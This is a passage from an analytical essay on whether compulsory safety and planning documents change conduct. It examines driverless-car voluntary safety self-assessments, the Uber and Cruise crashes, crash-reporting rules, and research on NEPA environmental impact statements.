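In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) developed a related theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's research. Many adopted largely symbolic policies and procedures that left old patterns of discrimination in place. Edelman argues that lawyers on both sides, and eventually judges, came to accept the employers' idea of compliance. An employer's policy could then influence the legal standard by which a court judged that employer.

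Discrimination might have been worse without the policies, so its persistence doesn't prove that they achieved nothing. What companies usually write in their safety cases could still become the legal standard for driverless cars, because a judge weighing a safety case under the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act might well compare it with what other manufacturers have written.

In a review of the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec picked out three conditions that Edelman associates with symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries (professionals who interpret the law for companies). The Texas statement meets the first two, with its loosely worded promise about traffic law.

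Hiring an auditor may not solve the problem. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that when auditors find the work itself hard to examine, they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. A company can then pass the audit by keeping a well-documented system. An auditor of a safety case might confirm that the company has a procedure for reviewing hazards without checking whether it found the right ones.

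The sociologist Lee Clarke studied a more extreme kind of paperwork in *Mission Improbable* (1999): plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage, such as enormous oil spills and nuclear war. Clarke called them fantasy documents. The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they reasoned from smaller and more familiar events, and their plans reassured people that someone was in control. The theory applies only where experience is missing. It doesn't cover a robotaxi company's plan for helping firefighters move a stalled car, because firefighters can practise the plan and complain if it fails. A plan for an event that has never happened and that nobody can rehearse deserves much more suspicion.

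### Why a planning rule can still be useful

Governments often require paperwork because companies know things that officials do not. Coglianese and Lazer defended this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can specify the equipment a company must use or the results it must achieve. Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead requires the company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them.

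American food-safety rules show what such planning involves. A processor must list the hazards at every stage of production and identify the points where it can control them. For each point, it must set a limit, monitor whether the limit is met, decide in advance what to do if it isn't, and keep records. Meat and poultry plants do not need government approval of their plans before they start, though inspectors can later find a plan inadequate.

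Coglianese and Lazer thought planning rules were most useful where companies differ greatly and officials struggle to measure results. If companies were alike, the government could prescribe one good method for all of them. It could also set a target and let companies choose their methods if results were easy to measure. Driverless cars seem to meet both conditions, because companies use different sensors and software and no regulator has an accepted test of driving competence.

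But a company that has written a plan may not act on it. Coglianese and Lazer modelled planning and acting as separate decisions. A company plans voluntarily if it expects to gain more from acting on the plan than the planning costs, and then acts voluntarily if the actual gain turns out to be positive. Some companies would do both without regulation. Others see no point in planning but would find improvements that pay for themselves if they had to look, so for them a duty to plan is enough. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this idea. It requires companies to write plans but not to carry them out, and about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects.

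Coglianese and Lazer suspected that most companies would neither plan adequately nor carry out an expensive plan unless the government enforced both steps. A filing requirement enforces the planning at best, so it works only for companies whose plans turn out to be profitable.

Forcing companies to act on their plans can also discourage them from planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will make the company spend $2 million on it, the company expects to lose $100,000 before paying for the planning. It would then rather not plan. Even if the regulator makes planning compulsory, the company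 can look carelessly or leave the expensive hazard out. The regulator asks the company to write the plan because the company has private knowledge, but that knowledge also lets it hide the problem.

An official has to understand the plan to catch such omissions. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it regulated, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, including 42 where the company had not completed its hazard analysis. The sample was less than 1 per cent of all plants, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. *Salmonella* contamination did fall after the rules came in, but the department had also set limits on *Salmonella*, so Coglianese and Lazer could not credit the planning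 alone.

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, compared planning rules for companies with federal agencies' duty to study the environmental effects of their projects. In related work, they concluded that management-based strategies can produce good results, but that the results are probably not significant or reliable enough to make these strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

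### When outcomes are hard to measure

Coglianese and Lazer recommended planning rules for situations where officials can't easily measure results. Meyer and Rowan expected paperwork to stop matching the actual work in much the same situations. Both can be right, because a company that has found a hazard still has to decide whether to fix it. Planning should improve the company's conduct if the fix also serves its own interests, or if outsiders can tell whether it has made the fix. The company is more likely to comply only on paper if the fix is expensive and nobody outside can see whether it has been made.

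A document that improves conduct may still be useless for comparing companies. Spence observed that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. The same could happen with a hazard analysis that saves companies more than it costs. Careful and careless companies would both write one and become somewhat safer, but a reader still couldn't tell them apart. A state that wants to improve the whole industry could reasonably require such a document, but it shouldn't use it to choose which companies to trust.

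The kind of hazard matters as much as the kind of company. If writing a safety case exposes a gap in the plans for handling a failed sensor, and the fix takes a week and prevents embarrassing breakdowns, the company will probably make the change even if no official reads the document. If the analysis instead suggests that the car sometimes misses pedestrians at dusk, and the remedy is a new sensor and a year's delay, the company has a strong reason to describe the problem vaguely or leave the test out of the plan. A rule that rewards the company simply for filing gives it no reason to do otherwise.

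## What driverless-car companies wrote in their voluntary safety self-assessments

A VSSA earns a company no federal benefit, so the company has less reason to lie in one than in a document that secures a permit, but it also has little reason to disclose anything embarrassing. After nine years of the programme, we can see what companies choose to disclose when nobody evaluates the documents.

### What NHTSA asked for

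The first version, from 2016, was a 15-point assessment that NHTSA suggested it might later make compulsory. A year later the agency cut it to 12 points. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, a page of questions and answers, the agency dropped privacy, ethics and registration, along with data sharing beyond what investigators need to reconstruct crashes. NHTSA also stopped covering Level 2 systems. That may explain why Tesla published nothing in the early years, but not why it is still missing from the index after certifying its Texas robotaxis at Level 4.

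The 12 remaining elements are system safety, the operational design domain, detecting and responding to objects and events, fallback when the system fails, validation methods, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education, and compliance with federal, state and local law. For validation, NHTSA suggested combining simulation, track tests and road tests, but it did not set a pass mark or ask for the results. It supplied a template for only one element, as an example of the kind of information a company might give. It also asked companies to be concise, to leave out confidential business information, and not to describe every step they had taken.

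NHTSA strongly encouraged states not to turn the guidance into law. Some states consult the documents when they issue permits anyway.

### Who published one

Waymo published the first voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) in October 2017, and for some months no other company followed. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, a press release from early 2018, called this failure proof that voluntary standards did not work. The number of published VSSAs then rose slowly.

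| Date | Companies with a VSSA | Size of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 1 | 49 companies with California test permits |
| November 2019 | 16 | 62 companies with California test permits |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 companies, by NHTSA's count |
| August 2026 | 26 on the index, plus 9 removed links | No comparable count |

Until 2025, NHTSA's paperwork estimates allowed for 20 new VSSAs a year. NHTSA then cut the figure to four, the average for the previous three years, which reduced the industry's expected annual effort from 12,000 hours to 2,400. The agency estimated that each VSSA took a company 600 hours, at a labour cost of about $70,600. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA assumed that a member of staff could read each one thoroughly in under an hour, and estimated the total federal cost at $256 a year.

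In 2017 NHTSA assumed companies would want to update their self-assessments. By late 2024 it knew of two that had added appendices but none that had revised the full document. Waymo had issued a new edition of its safety report in 2020, so the agency doesn't seem to have followed the documents closely.

The index is also a poor historical record. NHTSA links to each company's website and removes the link when it stops working. The nine companies removed include Uber, Lyft, Argo AI, TuSimple and Starsky Robotics, all of which closed or gave up their American driverless-car programmes. A researcher comparing the failed companies' assessments with the survivors' would have to look for archived copies. Apple is still listed, although it abandoned its car project in 2024.

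Of the five companies whose fleets were on the Texas register when enforcement began, Waymo, Nuro and Zoox appear on the index, but Tesla and Avride do not. Aviari, which Nevada approved in August, is also missing. A company missing from the index may still have published a VSSA. Bosch and BMW both once had one, but neither is on the current list or the list of removed links. NHTSA thanked Bosch by name in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*. In that announcement, the agency praised 12 companies "for their commitment to prioritizing safety", which is hard to reconcile with its warning that a place on the index is not an endorsement.

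### What the documents contain

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores the VSSAs against a common checklist, so the evidence here is the judgement of people who read some of them. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) reports that Ensar Becic, an investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found a good amount of detail in some, while others "read like marketing brochures". John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog had earlier described Waymo's in almost the same words, though he gave the company credit for publishing anything.

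The shortest self-assessments give little detail. Apple's, from 2019, was seven pages long and described in general terms how its test cars sensed their surroundings and how the company trained its safety drivers.

Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) was about 40 pages long. It reported 3.5 million miles of driving on public roads and 2.5 billion simulated miles in a single year. An appendix listed 47 driving skills that Waymo tested, including 28 that researchers in California had recommended. These figures measure how much Waymo tested its cars, not how well they performed. The company did not say how often its software failed a test, such as turning left across traffic, or how low the failure rate had to be before Waymo would remove the safety driver.

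BMW's assessment, published in 2020, covered a Level 3 system, which would drive on motorways while the person behind the wheel looked away, then hand back control when it needed help. Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* ranked it among the most thorough to date. The longest section dealt with the handover, the main danger in such a system, but gave the driver's warning time only as "several seconds". That vagueness matters because a car at 65 mph covers about 290 feet in three seconds and about 950 feet in ten. BMW added that it was still running studies with people unfamiliar with automated driving, in effect admitting that the design was unfinished. The Eno Center noted that other companies had not specified a handover procedure either.

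BMW's self-assessment includes some information about an unsolved problem, and Waymo's shows which skills the company thought worth testing, but neither contains results that could embarrass the company. Waymo published such results separately, in an October 2020 paper on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona. The paper describes 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and 29 more that, according to Waymo's simulations, would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over.

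The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted companies to state in their VSSAs how and where they would publish their crash and mileage data. NHTSA did not change the format, because the 2017 guidance set the contents and the renewal did not cover changes to that guidance. The agency's lack of urgency may also reflect its stated purpose for VSSAs, "to help support public trust and confidence" in automated vehicles. A company can serve that purpose without giving readers the information they need to judge how much trust is justified.

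### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be watching the road, but her phone was streaming a television programme.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. Volvo's automatic braking was off, partly because its radar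 and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but traced that distraction partly to how Uber managed safety. Uber's driverless-car division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In late 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year and dismissed nine of them.

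Uber published its VSSA on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. By then, an internal review and an external one had recommended reforms. By the time tests resumed that December, Uber had created a safety department, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Writing the VSSA may have helped Uber settle some details, but the crash gave the company a much stronger reason to change.

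A VSSA published before the crash also probably would not have warned anyone. Uber had a written phone policy and had designed a new tablet for its operators, so it could have truthfully said that it had considered the human-machine interface. NHTSA's guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was reasonable and appropriate. The NTSB thought the guidance made a weak case for such a basic precaution.

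The NTSB called NHTSA's guidance cursory and found that the published assessments varied considerably in topics and detail. It blamed this variation on NHTSA neither requiring nor assessing them. It therefore recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads, and that it evaluate each one to determine whether the company had appropriate safeguards, including ways to check that operators were paying attention.

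The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA declined to adopt these. In his reply, the acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. He promised to reconsider once there was more consensus (NHTSA (2020)). The NTSB repeated its request in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). NHTSA rejected both changes again when it renewed the programme in 2025. Both were still on NHTSA's list of open recommendations in June 2026.

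Owens had a point about the lack of agreed measures, but Uber's failures in Tempe were much more basic. An assessor could have asked who was in charge of safety, or how the company knew that a lone operator was watching the road, without a new metric. The NTSB similarly argued that reviewers should look at all the relevant safety areas together because performance measures may not exist.

In April 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to consider school buses when it examined self-assessments. That recommendation was still open in June 2026. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), by November federal regulators were investigating whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, in a case covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis. An evaluation six years earlier might have missed the fault because the software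 has changed so much since then, but it would have forced Waymo to explain to a regulator how it planned to handle school buses.

NHTSA's 2017 guidance also mentioned emergency vehicles among the encounters a driving system should handle. In July 2026 the head of the agency told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Mishaps on the road are partly why federal regulators are now preparing performance requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

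### What Cruise told its regulators

General Motors published a VSSA in 2018 for the car its subsidiary Cruise was developing. Like NHTSA's guidance, it had a section on behaviour after a crash.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

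Cruise's staff met several regulators the next day. They tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and they did not bring up the dragging. This account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said it saw only footage that ended with the first stop and learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written crash reports to NHTSA.

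The consequences came from four authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Besides the risk to the public, it cited misrepresentation of safety information.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports.
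- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the offence in November 2024 and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so fines of that size would hardly deter a company like it from hiding a damaging crash. Losing the permit did Cruise far more harm. It grounded its whole American fleet within days, its chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the cover-up was probably not the only reason.

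Prosecutors had a strong case because Cruise had to report a specific event, and a video showed what it had left out. A VSSA contains little that anyone could disprove like that. GM had considered what its car should do after a crash, but the car did the wrong thing when a person was underneath it.

### Compulsory crash reports

Cruise had to file those reports with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021. The order covers companies that make or operate automated driving systems, as well as makers of Level 2 systems. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and send an update on the tenth day. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report those crashes. They report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of more than $27,000 a day for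 each violation.

Unlike a VSSA, a crash report gives the time, place and circumstances of a particular crash, and the company cannot choose to report only its successes. NHTSA publishes the data, so anyone can search it for patterns. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported a three-year extension of crash reporting and cited the organisation's January 2026 survey, in which 89 per cent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

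The data still have large gaps. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and they may ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential. During 2025 Tesla did so for its descriptions of each crash, so a reader could learn that a Tesla robotaxi had hit something but not how.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which makes a proper comparison possible. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, combined the crash reports with mileage data for 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the streets where Waymo drives most and for injuries that people don't report to the police.

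They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. They also found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. In Waymo's own figures to June 2025, covering about 96 million miles, the reduction was 91 per cent for serious injuries and 80 per cent for injuries of any kind.

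The authors work for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result, and the adjustments for unreported human crashes are debatable. But outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's records and challenge the assumptions, which they can't do with a list of driving skills. The differences are also too large to be explained by modest errors in the adjustments. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets.

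The data from 56.7 million miles are weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so at the average rate there would be fewer than one death over that distance. An overall injury rate can also hide a particular fault. A car that illegally passes a school bus nearly always does so without hitting a child, so the mistake rarely appears in a count of injuries.

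### Whether a VSSA predicts safety

Waymo and GM published their assessments within about three months of each other. Waymo later produced the best safety evidence in the industry, while GM's Cruise lost its permits. A reader of both documents in 2018 would have struggled to predict this, since both covered the same 12 elements and neither gave failure rates. Uber had no VSSA when its car killed a pedestrian, and later published one as part of its response to the crash. We can't tell from Tesla's absence from the index whether its robotaxis are dangerous. *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination* (Gastelu, 2026) reports that NHTSA has begun examining how Tesla certified its Cybercab for public roads, which does not mean the agency has found fault.

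A proper test would compare the crash rates of companies that published a VSSA with those of companies that did not. Most of the 59 companies in NHTSA's count have driven too few miles for this comparison, just as California's minimum test mileage is too low to establish that a car is safe.

That leaves a handful of companies with large fleets. Five are on the Texas register, and all but Tesla and Avride have a VSSA on the index. If we had perfect crash rates for all five, the most striking pattern possible would be for Tesla and Avride to have the worst two. Even if publishing a VSSA had nothing to do with safety, there would be a one-in-ten chance of that result, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. It would therefore be weak evidence, and it wouldn't show that publishing makes companies safer, since careful companies may be more willing to publish.

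Comparing each company's crash rate before and after it published would avoid some of these problems, but most companies publish before they have driven many miles without a safety driver, so there is rarely enough earlier data. Researchers could learn more by scoring what each company wrote, for instance on whether it gave a failure rate or a threshold for removing the safety driver, and testing whether the scores predicted later crash rates. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to report their mileage, which would let researchers calculate those rates, but more companies would still need to publish something specific enough to score.

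## Whether preparing an environmental impact statement changes the project

An environmental impact statement (EIS) usually takes years to write, and for half a century a court could block a federal project if the agency's statement was poor. Researchers have also had time to study what happened after agencies completed their statements. The EIS is therefore a better test than the VSSA of whether compulsory documents change conduct. But the legal setting is different, because the agency responsible for the statement usually also decides whether the project goes ahead.

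### From exclusion to record of decision

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). Very few of them need a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Each agency lists categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment, such as routine building repairs. If no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. This leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the process, or to an EIS. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited official estimates that about 95 per cent of reviews were exclusions and less than 1 per cent were EISs.

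The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) described the usual steps for a full statement:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what the study should cover.
2. It publishes a draft that sets out the expected effects and the alternatives, and takes comments for at least 45 days.
3. It publishes the final statement and waits 30 days.
4. It issues a record of decision, which announces what it has chosen to do.

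### How courts made the duty enforceable

Some agencies at first treated the environmental impact statement as an attachment. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rules, an environmental report was included with the application for a nuclear plant, but the Commission's hearing boards could ignore it unless somebody raised an objection. NEPA required the statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review, and in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that this meant more than keeping it in the file. The Commission had to weigh the environmental costs itself, and judges could make it do so, although NEPA does not mention lawsuits. The plant in the case, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, still opened in 1975.

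The *Calvert Cliffs* court had suggested that a judge might also overturn a decision that plainly gave the environment too little weight. The Supreme Court largely ruled that out in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980). The federal housing department had approved low-income flats in Manhattan despite the objection that they would concentrate poverty in one neighbourhood. It had looked at other sites but found that moving the project would delay it by two years or more. The Supreme Court held that once the department had considered the consequences, a judge had no further role under NEPA.

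In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to mitigation, meaning measures that reduce a project's harm. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court ruled that the Service's statement had to discuss ways of protecting the deer, but that the Service did not have to complete a plan or carry one out. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

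An agency could therefore win in court by preparing its statement properly, and it had a strong reason to do so. According to Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, courts regarded vacatur, which cancels the agency's decision, as the "ordinary" remedy when an agency broke the rules. They sometimes sent a statement back for correction without cancelling the decision, and less often issued an injunction to stop work. If a court cancelled a developer's permit, the developer had to wait for a new study, even though no judge had found anything wrong with the project itself.

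### How often agencies were sued, and how often they lost

Federal courts have historically heard 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, or roughly one for every thousand actions the Act covers. Most of those actions are minor ones that nobody would bother to challenge, so this low rate, which NEPA's defenders often cite, greatly understates the risk for large projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University examined 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018, and found that opponents had challenged 28 per cent of them in court. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with a full EIS faced a court challenge, as reported in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

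Agencies win most of these cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022, and found that agencies won 71 per cent of the challenges to energy projects. If agencies lost the other 29 per cent, and that rate held for every lawsuit, a solar project with a full EIS would have had about a one-in-ten chance of defeat in court, and a wind project about one in seven. These estimates are rough, because cases that reach appeal may differ from those that end earlier. Still, a risk of that size is enough to make an agency's lawyers read the draft carefully.

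The threat of a lawsuit can make an environmental impact statement longer without improving the project. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, reported that agencies sometimes tried to write documents that would survive litigation, at the expense of making them useful for decisions. Adding an appendix on a minor effect takes an agency little work and leaves a future plaintiff with one less argument.

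The Supreme Court tried to change this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not looked closely enough at the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8 to 0, as Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*. It held that the Board did not have to consider those effects, and it told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.

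The ruling also weakened the remedy. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes the Court's statement that a judge does not always have to cancel an agency's decision while its impact statement is being fixed. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which is hostile to NEPA litigation, observes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger. Agencies' defeats came from lower courts, which must now defer to them.

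### Whether the forecasts come true

An EIS consists largely of forecasts, which researchers can check after the project goes ahead. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from a sample of 29 statements across the United States with what actually happened. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but the actual effect was unambiguously close to the forecast in less than 30 per cent of cases.

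Most of the other forecasts were too vague to be proved wrong. A prediction that a dam may have some effect on fishing, for example, is consistent with almost any number of fish. Vague forecasts also hold up better in court than precise ones, because a plaintiff can challenge a specific number.

In 1991 Ralf Buckley audited Australian environmental assessments, focusing on forecasts that gave numbers. He scored each forecast by the ratio between the predicted and actual effects, and the average accuracy was 44 per cent. It fell to 33 per cent where the damage was worse than predicted.

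In the most worrying audit, from 2006, James Kuipers and Ann Maest compared predicted and actual water quality at 25 American hard-rock mines. All 25 had been expected to meet water-quality standards, but 19 broke them. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against mining pollution, commissioned the work, and the mines were not a random sample, so the failure rate elsewhere could well be lower. Even so, because the forecasts were all favourable, a reader could not have used them to identify the six mines that met the standards.

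### Whether agencies change their plans

A statement with poor forecasts could still improve a project if writing it or hearing objections to it led the agency to choose a less harmful option. In 2016, John Ruple and Mark Capone compared the original proposals for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West with the versions finally approved, and found that the approved versions generally had smaller predicted impacts. In 2025, Ashley Stava and colleagues examined 108 statements and found that public comments had led to substantive changes in about six out of ten.

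This is the best systematic evidence that NEPA's defenders have, and I would not want to read too much into it either way.

A developer that expects to bargain may ask for more wells than it wants and give some up later, which makes the process look more effective than it was. But an agency that knows it must publish its plans may drop the worst ones before writing a draft, and a comparison that starts with the draft will miss that benefit.

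CEQ's 1997 review, *A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years*, relied on the views of people who had worked with the Act. They said it had made agencies consider consequences and listen to outsiders, but complained that agencies often began the impact study too late, after they had effectively made up their minds. The review cites Admiral James Watkins, who ran the Department of Energy under the first President Bush and had been under pressure to choose a technology for producing tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. He told Congress in 1992, "thank God for NEPA", because the process had given him time to avoid what he thought would have been a mistake. CEQ is responsible for the Act and had reason to present it favourably, but Watkins was describing his own decision.

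Agencies may also change a project to avoid writing a full statement. If an agency promises enough mitigation to bring the effects below "significant", it can stop at the short assessment. CEQ estimated in 1997 that agencies were writing about 50,000 assessments a year, while the number of draft, final and supplementary statements had fallen from about 2,000 in 1973 to 608 in 1995. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that these mitigation promises might be among NEPA's main benefits. On this view, the expense of a full EIS, which critics treat as pure waste, gives agencies a reason to make their projects less harmful.

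The benefit depends on somebody carrying out the promised mitigation. Karkkainen found that agencies seldom went back to check, and NEPA did not require them to. CEQ did not issue detailed guidance until 2011, when it told agencies to fund the mitigation they relied on and monitor whether it worked. There seems to be no national count of how many promised measures agencies carried out, so we can't say how much of this redesign actually happened.

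### The paperwork before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil escaped for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, which leased and regulated the seabed, had already written full environmental impact statements on its national leasing programme and on a group of lease sales in the Gulf, as well as a shorter assessment of the sale that included BP's block. These documents covered enormous areas, and none examined a catastrophic deepwater blowout in detail.

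When BP submitted its plan for the well itself in 2009, the Service approved it under a categorical exclusion. Officials reasoned that the earlier studies had dealt with the risks, and the law gave them only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the Service had carried out no meaningful NEPA review of the possible effects of drilling this well.

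BP also had a spill response plan, required by a different law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It listed sea lions, sea otters and walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. The commission found that text had been copied from government web pages without anyone checking whether it applied to the Gulf. The plan's contacts included a turtle expert who had died several years earlier. When members of Congress compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, they found much of the same wording, and three of the other four plans also mentioned walruses. The companies had used the same contractor.

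BP's claim about its equipment mattered more than the plan's mention of walruses, which was embarrassing but harmless. In the plan, BP put its capacity to recover oil at nearly 500,000 barrels a day, about eight times the well's peak leak rate, yet skimming vessels collected only about 3 per cent of the oil.

The Service could have rejected the spill plan, so filing it did not legally guarantee approval. But the Service approved a plan for the Gulf that mentioned walruses, which don't live there, so in practice its review did little more than confirm that the plan had arrived. We can't tell from this case how many other plans were as bad, but the shared text suggests that the problem went well beyond BP.

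### Why nobody knows how much harm NEPA prevents

No study appears to have convincingly measured whether NEPA improves the environment. The Act took effect for every federal agency on 1 January 1970, so there was no similar group of agencies without it. Researchers can't simply compare projects with and without a full EIS, because agencies write full statements for the projects they expect to do the most damage. Comparing projects just above and just below the threshold of significance is also unreliable, because agencies redesign projects to get below it.

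Better evidence on compulsory planning comes from factories. During the 1990s, 14 states had laws that made manufacturing plants review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report the chemicals they release. She compared the changes at plants that had to plan with the changes at plants in states without such laws. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the plants and of any trend that affected the whole country.

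Plants subject to the planning laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30 per cent more than other plants did. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. Bennear could detect the effect for about six years. A likely explanation is that plants found cheap ways to save, such as reusing a solvent, when they prepared their first plans, and found fewer when they prepared later ones.

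The figure may be too high. Plants reported their own releases and did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a set amount of it, so a small cut in use could remove a large release from the data. Bennear estimated in 2008 that this reporting threshold could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Several states also offered plants technical help, which may explain some of the decline. Even so, this is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, at least for a while.

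The 30 per cent figure should not be applied to environmental impact statements, because a factory that wastes less solvent saves money, while a highway agency that moves a road away from a wetland usually pays more for the road. Bennear's result supports the theory of required planning where the fix is cheap, but does not show whether the theory holds where the fix is expensive.

### What the process costs

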